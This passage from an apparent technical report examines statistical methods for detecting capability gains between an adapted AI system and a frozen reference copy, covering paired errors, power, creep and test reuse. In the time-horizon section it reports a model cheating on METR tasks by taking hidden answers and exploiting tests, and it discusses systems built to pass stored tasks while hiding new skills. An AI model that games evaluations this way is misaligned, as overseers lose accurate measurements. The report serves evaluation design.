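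Exact reproduction helps when a company disputes a result, because both sides can replay the run. It doesn't make the score more accurate, since 1,000 identical replies contain no more information than one. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his simple case, a model at temperature zero gets each uncertain question either right every time or wrong every time. The total variance is the same as with one attempt at normal temperature, but further attempts can no longer reduce it. The tester would also be measuring the system at different settings from those evaluators approved.

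Agent test scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

| Resource limit | Runs that crashed for technical reasons | Effect on the score |
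|---|---|---|
| Strictly what each task specifies | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times that | 2.1% | No clear change, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher, because agents could now use heavier tools |

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this. It advises being sceptical of differences between systems of less than 3 points unless their test set-ups match.

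If the reference copy ran under tight resource limits and the adapted system under generous ones, a 6-point gain could appear even though nothing had changed, and adding tasks would not remove it. The tester should therefore run both systems on the same machines in the same period, alternating between them. The limits may still distort the comparison if they suit one system better. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch. An adapted system that had learned to install the tools first would lose points under tight limits.

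The solution is to set limits that neither system often reaches. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0 by running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and choosing settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach.

Graders can introduce errors too. Terminal-Bench repaired 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable automatic checks. Its version numbers now show whether a change calls for a rerun, a regrade or neither. Testers face the same choice with the frozen copy's old results.

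### The error on a single delta

The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an endless supply of similar tasks would give. For tasks marked pass or fail,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* the number of tasks. A system that passes 40% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 36% to 44%.

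To compare two systems that attempted different tasks, the tester combines their errors:

unpaired standard error = √(error of the adapted system² + error of the reference copy²)

With both systems near 40% on 500 tasks each, that is about 3.1 points.

A reference test can do better because both systems attempt the same tasks. Each task then gives a difference of +1 if only the adapted system passes, −1 if only the reference copy passes, and 0 if they get the same result. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from these differences. For pass-or-fail tasks it comes to

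paired standard error = √((*d* − Δ²) ÷ *n*)

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two results differ and Δ is the capability delta. If the results differ on 20% of 500 tasks and the delta is small, the standard error is √(0.20 ÷ 500), or 2 points. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Miller expects this even of unrelated models, and it should be truer still of a system and its own earlier version.

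In the example of 200 tasks, suppose the adapted system passed 30 tasks that the reference copy failed and failed 10 that the copy passed. The delta is 10 points, and the paired standard error is √((0.20 − 0.01) ÷ 200), or 3.1 points. The 95% interval is about 4 to 16 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the true gain could still be below the margin of 5. A rule has to specify whether to resolve that uncertainty in favor of the company or the regulator.

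A paired test can detect a difference between two setups even when their intervals overlap. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with its old software, Vivaria, and with Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). Despite the overlap, a paired test on the task scores found that o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. But when METR used its enlarged set of tasks, o3's horizons on the two platforms were nearly equal.

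### Tasks that come in groups

These formulas assume that each task is a separate draw, but benchmark writers often make several tasks from one source. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong, so the questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Miller's correction adds a term for the tasks that share a group:

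clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × *G*

To get *G*, the tester takes every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group, multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score, and adds up the products. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, *G* is positive and the error grows. For a capability delta, the tester replaces each task's score with the difference between the adapted model's score and the reference copy's.

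Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's standard error is about three times as large as the ordinary formula suggests. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Dangerous-capability tests are likely to have this problem, because a tester may write ten tasks around one vulnerable program. If the adapted system has learned about that program, it may gain on all ten at once, and the ordinary formula would make this look like strong evidence of a general gain.

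In an experiment by Ban and colleagues, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested on 1,756 positions. It passed 522 that the initial program had failed and failed 139 that the initial program had passed, a gain of 21.8 percentage points with a paired standard error of 1.4. The positions came from recorded games, and positions from the same game resemble one another, so the true error is probably larger. The gain is big enough to survive a considerable correction, but a gain of 3 or 4 points might not be.

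### How small a gain a test can find

A test that finds no significant gain is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. Power is the chance that a test detects a true gain of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that the test will detect with a chosen power, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The table applies this under the same assumptions as before, with results that differ on 20% of tasks in the paired case and scores near 40% in the unpaired case. All the figures are calculated, assuming one attempt per task.

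| Tasks | Minimum detectable effect, paired | Minimum detectable effect, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 15.4 points | 23.9 points |
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 500 | 5.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 3,900 | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes a benchmark of 66 tasks. With so few tasks, a comparison that runs each system once could easily miss a 10-point gain. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 3,900 tasks if results are paired by task, or 9,400 if they aren't. Either is more than anyone is likely to write for a secret test of dangerous skills.

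These effects are relative to zero. To show that a gain exceeds a margin of 5 points, the tester needs an interval that lies entirely above 5. With 500 paired tasks, the measured gain has to be about 9 points, and the true gain has to be about 10.6 points for the test to succeed 80% of the time. A company's model could therefore exceed the margin by several points without the tester being able to prove it.

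Repeated attempts help up to a point. Miller's general formula for the number of tasks needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ *K*_A + σ_R² ÷ *K*_R) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the gain to be detected, ω² measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from task to task, σ_A² and σ_R² measure the randomness in the adapted system's and the reference copy's answers, and *K*_A and *K*_R are their numbers of attempts per task. More attempts reduce only the two σ² terms. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one attempt per task to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6, because the ω² term would remain.

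If good tasks are plentiful, the tester should add new tasks rather than repeat the same ones. Under Miller's assumptions, 2,000 tasks with one attempt each give a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the same number of runs split across 200 tasks with ten attempts each gives about 2.7. Repeats make more sense when tasks are scarce. The tester then has to average each task's attempts before calculating the error, because counting ten attempts at one task as ten tasks would make the result look far too precise.

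The share of tasks on which the two results differ determines how many tasks the test needs, so the tester should measure it. Running the reference copy twice gives a lower limit on this share, because the two runs will disagree on some tasks by chance. If the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, as in Miller's simple case, two single runs of an unchanged model will disagree on a third of them. The minimum detectable effect with 500 tasks would then be about 7.2 points instead of 5.6. The two runs also check the test itself, since a gap of 8 points between their scores would mean something is wrong with the set-up.

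### Statistical models of the whole test

Evaluators can also fit one statistical model to every attempt on every task. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend generalised linear mixed models. A simple version for a reference test would be

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = system + task + adjustment for this system on this task

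The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The system term is a fixed number for each of the two systems, and the task terms are modeled as random draws from a wider population of tasks. The formula resembles the one from item response theory, but here its purpose is to measure uncertainty rather than to link two exams. Fitting the model gives estimates of how hard each task is and how much of the variation comes from each source. The tester can use the variation estimates to decide whether to add more tasks or more attempts.

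Fitting a statistical model also requires the tester to state what the result covers. According to a summary on the website Future Ethics, the NIST report criticises evaluations for confusing accuracy on the questions in a benchmark with accuracy in general. If a breach rule concerns only the 500 tasks in the set, the tester can ignore the chance involved in selecting them, and enough repeated attempts will show whether the rule was breached. If it concerns skill at that kind of work, the selection is a source of error that repeats alone cannot remove. A regulator who limits a system's ability to write exploits will want the rule to cover the general skill.

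The AI Security Institute has built a similar tool, HiBayES, for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions that are grouped by subject area. The institute warns that conventional methods, which ignore these levels, can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A company facing a breach finding could hire a statistician to fit a different model and might get a different verdict. A difference in log-odds is also harder to explain in a hearing than "30 tasks gained, 10 lost". A sensible approach is to base the finding on the paired difference, with a correction for groups, and use the fuller statistical model to plan the test and identify the sources of uncertainty. Either way, the tester should choose the method of analysis before seeing any results.

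### Ten benchmarks at once

A test needs several benchmarks, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each of ten independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Half of these false differences would be losses. The chance of at least one false gain is about 22%, which is still too high for a finding that could lead a company to lose its approval. The largest of the ten deltas will also tend to look impressive even when every true gain is zero, averaging about 3 points if each delta has a standard error of 2 points.

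The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the ten benchmarks and tests each one at 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the benchmarks are independent. But it also raises the minimum detectable effect with 500 paired tasks from 5.6 points to 7.3, so the tester catches fewer real gains. The 5% can also be divided unequally. For example, a tester could allow 2% for each of two dangerous-capability benchmarks and split the remaining 1% among the other eight, which would keep the test sensitive where a missed gain would do the most harm.

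Another option is to treat an alarm as a reason to retest, and to call a breach only if the gain reappears on new tasks. With a second set of the same size, the chance of a false gain on the same benchmark both times is under 1% across all ten benchmarks. The retest has to use new tasks because the original ones may happen to favor the adapted model, and would favor it again. But a true gain at the minimum detectable effect would show up both times in only 64% of cases, so this method also misses more real gains. Neither method helps if a faulty server slows the reference copy in every test, since that would create false gains on many benchmarks at once. Repeating the whole set of tests every month adds further chances of a false alarm.

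### The case of time horizons

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measurements of AI agents, and METR publishes their uncertainty in unusual detail. Its suite has 228 software and research tasks in about 80 families, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would take. A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

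where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the time horizon and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is a half.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It randomly draws from the real task families, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

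| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom. At the pace METR estimated for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, that range covers about six months of progress at the frontier. The gain from a few weeks of routine adaptation would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

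A reference test could get a narrower interval for the ratio of two horizons by using the same random draws of tasks for the adapted system and the reference copy, and calculating the ratio for each draw. METR draws its samples separately for each model, so the ratio would include the sampling noise of both. With shared draws, much of that noise cancels. The large errors in estimated task lengths would partly cancel too. METR thinks a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

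The horizon also depends on how METR fits the curve. The 320-minute figure dates from January 2026. In March, METR removed a term that had wrongly biased the fit towards shallow curves, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The change affected strong models most because the suite provides little evidence about very long tasks. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just 5 of them, and none takes over 30 hours.

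With so few long tasks, results on trivial ones can change the horizon. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. An adapted system that had become more dependable at simple work could therefore appear to have lost capability. METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. The reasonable ones gave horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and a curve with the same steepness for all models best predicted results on unseen task families. A reference tester could fit one steepness to both systems, and should look at the paired results on long tasks as well as the fitted horizon.

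How cheating was scored changed a result more than any of these factors. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model took hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures. Counting them as successes raises the horizon more than twentyfold, while discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

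How the tester counts cheating can decide the result of a reference test. Suppose both systems solve 200 of 500 tasks without cheating, and the adapted system cheats on 30 others while the reference copy cheats on 5. If cheating counts as failure, the delta is zero. If it counts as success, the scores are 46% and 41%, and the delta is 5 points. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the delta is about 2 points, but the two systems are no longer scored on the same set of tasks.

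Counting cheating as failure best fits the purpose of a capability test, because a system that has copied an answer has not shown that it could work it out. But exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself a skill that matters for computer security, so the tester should separately report how often each system cheats. METR thinks that prompts and task wording also influence the cheating rate, so a rise could come from a change in the scaffold.

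## Repeated testing and gains that build up in small steps

A test result covers only the version that the tester froze, so a company that keeps changing its system must have it retested repeatedly. The tester has to choose whether to compare each new version with the original certified model (a fixed reference) or with the last version that passed (a moving reference).

### How small steps add up

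Suppose a rule tolerates a gain of 2 points and each update adds 1.5. The figures are invented, as arithmetic, and leave out noise.

| Update | Gain over the last version that passed | Result | Gain over the certified model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Pass | 1.5 | Pass |
| 2 | 1.5 | Pass | 3.0 | Breach |
| 6 | 1.5 | Pass | 9.0 | Breach |
| 12 | 1.5 | Pass | 18.0 | Breach |

With the moving reference, the tester never finds a breach, even though the system has gained 18 points after twelve updates, nine times the margin. With the fixed reference, the tester finds a breach at the second update. Creep is a large total change made up of steps that each pass the test. At one new version every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported for Composer, twelve updates take two and a half days. Creep can happen without anyone intending it, but a company could also cause it deliberately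 by splitting one large release into a dozen small ones.

Noise further weakens tests against a moving reference. With 500 paired tasks, the minimum detectable effect was 5.6 points, so a step of 1.5 points would usually go unnoticed even if the rule tolerated no gain. Against a fixed reference, the steps add up until they are large enough to measure, but this takes longer than the table suggests. With the same 500 tasks, a tester who has to prove a gain of more than 2 points reaches an 80% chance of doing so at about the fifth update, when the total gain is 7.5 points.

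A fixed reference also avoids false alarms when a system recovers from a temporary loss. If an update trained on bad data lowers the system's score by 4 points and the next update restores them, the repair would count as a breach when compared with the previous version, even though the system has gained nothing over the certified model. Comparing each version with the one before still helps identify which update caused a jump, but the margin should apply to the total change from the reference.

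### Medical software and the opposite worry

If regulators require each new drug only to be almost as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Researchers call this slow decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it would also happen to medical AI. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only algorithms that stayed the same. It was considering a scheme in which a maker agrees on a procedure for updates and then follows it without further review. That scheme has since developed into guidance on planned changes.

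The software in their simulations sorts patients into sick and healthy. Its two measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

Two simple policies differ only in the reference. A new version has to be acceptable compared with the original under Baseline, or with the version now in use under Reset. Both policies test at the 5% level each time, and neither limits how many mistakes build up over the years.

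Feng and colleagues therefore defined two error rates that cover a sequence of decisions. Both count bad approvals, meaning approvals of a version that is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it:

- bad approval count = expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time
- bad approval ratio = bad approvals in the window ÷ (1 + new benchmarks in the window)

A benchmark here is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The ratio lets a maker that delivers real improvements make a few more mistakes. It divides by benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. A matching ratio counts versions wrongly named as benchmarks.

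The policies that control these rates combine two techniques. Gate-keeping compares a new version with each approved version in order, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first failure. Since the new version must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the full error level without any correction for their number. Alpha-investing manages the tolerated error, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. The policy starts with a fixed amount, uses some to test each proposed version, and gets it back when the test is old enough to leave the window. Under the ratio policy, new benchmarks also add to the budget. With an endless window, no alpha is returned, and the policy eventually has too little left to approve even good updates.

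Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, proposals improved for a while, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version and the highest expected number of bad approvals in any window.

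| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Reset | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| Bad approval count | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| Bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

Reset let the software lose 7 points of sensitivity, and about as much specificity, through a series of acceptable steps. Baseline stopped that decline but did badly in the other simulation, where the original was so weak that almost any version beat it. The software could therefore improve a lot and then lose much of the improvement. The two controlled policies did well in both simulations, but when every proposal was a large improvement, their caution meant that good versions reached patients later. Averaged over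 time, sensitivity was about 75% under the controlled policies, 77% under Reset and 79% when every update was accepted automatically.

### What changes when the worry is gain

These policies protect patients from software that gets worse, so the comparison has to be reversed before its lessons apply to a capability limit, which is meant to catch a system that gets better.

Creep works the same way for gains as for losses, and Reset is the same as using a moving reference. But Baseline's weakness mostly disappears when the goal is to limit capability. In medicine, good software could slide back towards a poor original under Baseline. The equivalent here is a system that loses skills and then regains them up to the certified level, which evaluators have already accepted. A regulator who wants a ceiling therefore needs to compare new versions only with the certified model, not with every version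 that has passed.

The burden of proof may also differ. Under the medical policies, the maker has to show that an update is acceptable, and if the data are too noisy to tell, the old version stays. If a breach is declared only when the gain clearly exceeds the margin, noisy data favour the company. Repeated testing then increases the risk of a wrong result by luck, which means eventually passing a system over the limit if the company has to prove compliance, or failing a compliant one if the regulator has to prove a breach.

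### False alarms over a year

Suppose a tester examines a system every week at the 5% level and its true gain never reaches the point at which the rule would call a breach. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The expected number of false alarms is 2.6. If the tester keeps using the same tasks, the tests won't be independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then lower, but the expected number is still 2.6, so the alarms come in clusters. An unlucky set of tasks could make a company appear to be in breach for weeks.

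Looking at results before a test has finished has the same effect. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, let a language model repeatedly revise an automated analyst that decides whether to launch new features in an online shop. In one run, the model proposed checking the results on each of a trial's 14 days instead of only at the end. This would have raised the false launch rate from the 5% target to 17%. After the validation procedure rejected the change, the model proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the last day.

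### Spending an error budget

One remedy is to divide a fixed total chance of a false alarm among the weekly tests, just as a tester can divide it among several benchmarks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of ever accepting a useless change. Here are three ways to divide a 5% total chance of a false alarm among weekly tests.

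| Test | Equal shares for 52 tests | Shares falling as 1/*k*, for 52 tests | Shares of 5% ÷ *k*(*k* + 1), with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.096% | 1.10% | 2.5% |
| 2nd | 0.096% | 0.55% | 0.83% |
| 10th | 0.096% | 0.11% | 0.045% |
| 52nd | 0.096% | 0.021% | 0.0018% |

Equal shares are the easiest to explain but require knowing the number of tests in advance. With 500 paired tasks, they raise the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to about 8.3. The shares in the last column add up to 5% however long the testing continues, but they leave almost nothing for later tests. They therefore suit a system likely to change most soon after approval, but they are poorly suited to creep, which is largest at the end.

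Record-keeping matters as much as the formula. Under Wu and colleagues' protocol, the tester reserves a share before seeing any results, counts failed and interrupted attempts, and never restarts the count without reporting it. Wu and colleagues also simulated 40-round runs without a proper test, in which a program adjusted its settings for numerical calculations and kept any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. At one of their two accuracy requirements, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

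### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Dividing a budget still assumes that each test's size is fixed in advance. A tester with 200 results that point towards a breach will want to add more tasks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of covering the true value at one chosen sample size, but adding tasks until the interval looks convincing lowers that chance.

Betting tests avoid this problem. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each task, bets a fixed fraction *λ* of the current stake that the adapted system will do better than the reference copy:

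new stake = old stake × (1 + *λ* × difference on the task)

The difference is the paired comparison's result of +1, −1 or 0. If the adapted system is no better, the stake doesn't tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the tester checks the results and whenever the tester stops.

In the 200-task example, the adapted system alone passed 30 tasks and the copy alone passed 10. With *λ* = 0.25, the stake ends at 1.25³⁰ × 0.75¹⁰, or about 45, which is enough to conclude that there was some gain. To test for a gain above a margin of 5 points, the tester subtracts 0.05 from each difference. The stake then ends at about 3.8, so there is no breach yet. The tester may add tasks, and if the results continue at the same rate, the stake will reach 20 after about 450 tasks in total.

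A tester can run such a bet for every possible size of gain and keep the sizes that no bet has ruled out. This gives a confidence sequence, which has one interval for each sample size and a 95% chance that all of them contain the true gain. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size. The best *λ* depends on the unknown gain, so Wu and colleagues split the stake equally among four fractions between 0.1 and 0.75.

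With new tasks each week, a single stake could run for the whole year and test whether the gain stayed within the margin throughout. But if the gain stayed within the margin for months, the stake would shrink almost to nothing, and a later jump would take a long time to detect. The tester can solve this by holding back part of the stake and starting a new bet each week, which again amounts to spending a budget.

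*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test of this kind for changed models. It compares a model's behaviour with a baseline model's and raises an alarm only when the distance between them exceeds a chosen tolerance. The test limits false alarms no matter when testing stops and, under certain assumptions, will eventually detect any shift larger than the tolerance. The distance doesn't show whether the model has improved, so someone testing capabilities would still have to check that separately.

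Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, puts similar tests inside an agent that edits its own scaffold around a frozen model. Each round produces a record of the decision and the error budget used. A regulator could ask for the same kind of record. Sengupta cautions that nobody has proved that the classical guarantees hold when an agent produces the data used to judge it.

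### What a reused test gives away

Writing good tasks is slow, so testers are tempted to use the same set every time, and the company then learns something about the tasks from each result. Reuse matters even if the company never sees a question, because it can submit several variants of an update and keep one that passes. Suppose ten variants each have a true gain of 6 points, the margin is 5, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points. The lowest measured gain will be about 3 points on average. A company that keeps that variant has selected the one whose gain the test underestimated most, and its true gain is still above the margin.

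Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a new version of their automated analyst could copy a trusted method's decisions on every stored test case and make mistakes on everything else. It would pass the benchmark but have a 100% error rate in use. The equivalent in a capability test is a system that performs like its reference copy on the stored tasks and uses its new skills elsewhere.

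Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit what the developer learns about the test data by reporting only whether each update passed. The sequence of answers is then all the developer can learn from the test. For four updates, the possible sequences form a branching tree of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 tests, of which only four will be run. If the tester controls the error across the whole tree, the error guarantee holds however the developer responds to each answer.

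Dividing a 5% error budget equally among 15 tests leaves 0.33% for each, and the number of tests roughly doubles with each further update. Feng and colleagues therefore use alpha-recycling, which passes an accepted update's share of the error budget to the tests that follow that success. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, since tests of nearly identical models tend to produce the same errors. In their experiments, both changes let more good updates through.

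A breach test against a fixed reference can avoid most of this burden. Until the tester finds a breach, the company receives the same answer every time, so only one sequence of answers is possible. To limit false alarms, the tester needs to correct for the number of tests but not for the whole tree of possible answers. Recycling adds little, because shares of the false-alarm allowance become available for reuse only when the tester finds a breach.

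The size of the saving follows from a formula by Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. Their method, REUSE, lets a self-improving system use one test set repeatedly and returns only the decision on each proposed change. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about

√(2 × *d* × ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks, *d* is the share on which the two systems differ, and *δ* is the part of the error budget left for that comparison. With *n* = 500, *d* = 20% and one candidate per round, this comes to 6.4 points in the first round. In round 52 it is 9.9 points if the method has accepted no change so far and 15.5 if it has accepted five, because five acceptances could have fallen in 2.3 million different patterns.

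Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that learned to classify forest types, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The simplest rival method kept whichever change scored highest on the reused set. Over 30 runs, it accepted 75 changes that brought no improvement on separate data, almost a fifth of the total. REUSE accepted no such changes and ended with nearly the same real improvement, 7.02 points against 7.04.

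*PACE* (2026) supports a less cautious approach, testing each change at a fixed error level without correcting for earlier rounds, because a corrected version sometimes missed a real improvement entirely. The paper acknowledges that this does not limit the error across the whole run. In the forest experiment, a simplified version of *PACE* accepted only 4 useless changes in 30 runs with the smaller test set. A developer can tolerate this, since a useless change does little harm. But a wrong breach finding could lead to a company losing its approval, so a regulator has more reason to limit the total error.

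REUSE compares each change with the current system, so it can't replace the reference copy. It keeps a running lower limit on the total improvement, but each step adds only its proven part, so twelve steps too small to prove would add nothing.

The safest protection is to write or generate the test after freezing the version. In their study of automated analysts, Sun and colleagues simulate new data for each proposed version and compare the version with the same reference method, partly to keep small differences from accumulating. One of their two examples tests whether a copy of a drug acts like the original. There, in 4 of 20 runs, a fixed benchmark accepted a version with too many false positives, which never happened with new data. The fixed benchmark did not make this mistake in the other example, about a shop, where it happened to cover the cases in which the harmful updates went wrong.

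Simulated trials are easy to run, but a tester can't easily produce hundreds of new hacking tasks. A reasonable compromise is to reuse a secret set for routine checks, report only whether the system passed, and confirm any apparent breach on new tasks. A company accused of a breach will want to see the evidence, so the tester should then give it the disputed tasks and stop using them.

### When the reference grows old

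The main objection to a fixed reference is that its performance can decline as conditions change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that a locked medical algorithm can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The same happens to a reference copy that has never seen the latest software. Suppose it scored 42% at approval and scores 36% on tasks of the same kind two years later, while an adapted system that has been kept up to date still scores 42%. The delta is 6 points, which exceeds a margin of 5, although the adapted system does no better than the reference did at approval. On this view, a fixed reference penalizes ordinary maintenance.

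Changing conditions also weaken the methods for controlling errors. In one simulation in Feng and colleagues' 2019 study, the ranking of old and new versions changed over time. The bad-approval-count policy did worse than making no updates, with an average sensitivity of 68.7% against 71.2%. Feng's 2020 paper proposes a policy that learns how readily to approve updates and lets the software decline to make a prediction when it is unsure. But this policy limits the average error over time, which is not enough for a regulator worried about a dangerous skill, because good results in other months don't offset a serious error in one.

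Letting the reference follow the system would bring creep back. It would be better to let the reference advance only through recertification, a full new evaluation after which the adapted system may become the new reference copy. In the example, the company would apply for recertification and show that its system had kept pace without becoming more dangerous. With recertification, somebody examines the accumulated change before accepting it, whereas a moving reference absorbs the change automatically whenever a small step passes.

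Feng and colleagues considered a similar arrangement in 2019. Their two controlled policies could not limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates, so they suggested that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic procedure in between. Such a review would also be a natural time to start a new error budget.

Small gains can also build up across recertifications. A system that gains 4 points between reviews and passes each one will be 40 points ahead after ten. Reviewers who look only at the latest 4 points will miss the total. They should judge what the system can do now, and the tester should keep the first certified model so that every review also reports the total gain since then.

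## What the testing costs and how often to do it

Testing against a frozen reference copy catches slow capability gains only if it is repeated, and each round costs money. The best public cost figures for AI agents come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down these costs by task. The median cost of one attempt ranged from $0.18 for a competitive-programming problem to $3.26 for a software repair, but with one expensive model each repair cost $32.

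### Where the money goes

| Part | What drives the cost | When the tester pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Tasks, attempts and token limits | Every round, for each configuration |
| Environments | Engineers who set up servers, websites and sandboxes | Once per benchmark, plus repairs |
| Human baselines | Skilled people who do the tasks themselves | Once per set of tasks |
| Expert graders | Answers that no program can check | Every round |
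| Elicitation | Extra attempts, better prompts and tools | Every round, equally for both systems |
| Keeping the old model runnable | Hosting, old software, old hardware | All the time |

Before the leaderboard had shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, and running it one task at a time could take weeks. Kapoor and colleagues cut the running time to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Several scaffolds still broke and needed repairs when OpenAI removed one option from the interface to two of its models. The team also had to throw out results it had already paid for after discovering that one scaffold had leaked data into the test.

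A capability delta compares two systems, so testers need a human baseline only if they want to express the margin in human terms, such as a time horizon. According to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025), Epoch received $70,000 for work that included a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on some FrontierMath problems. The grant also paid for testing models, so the human baseline alone cost less.

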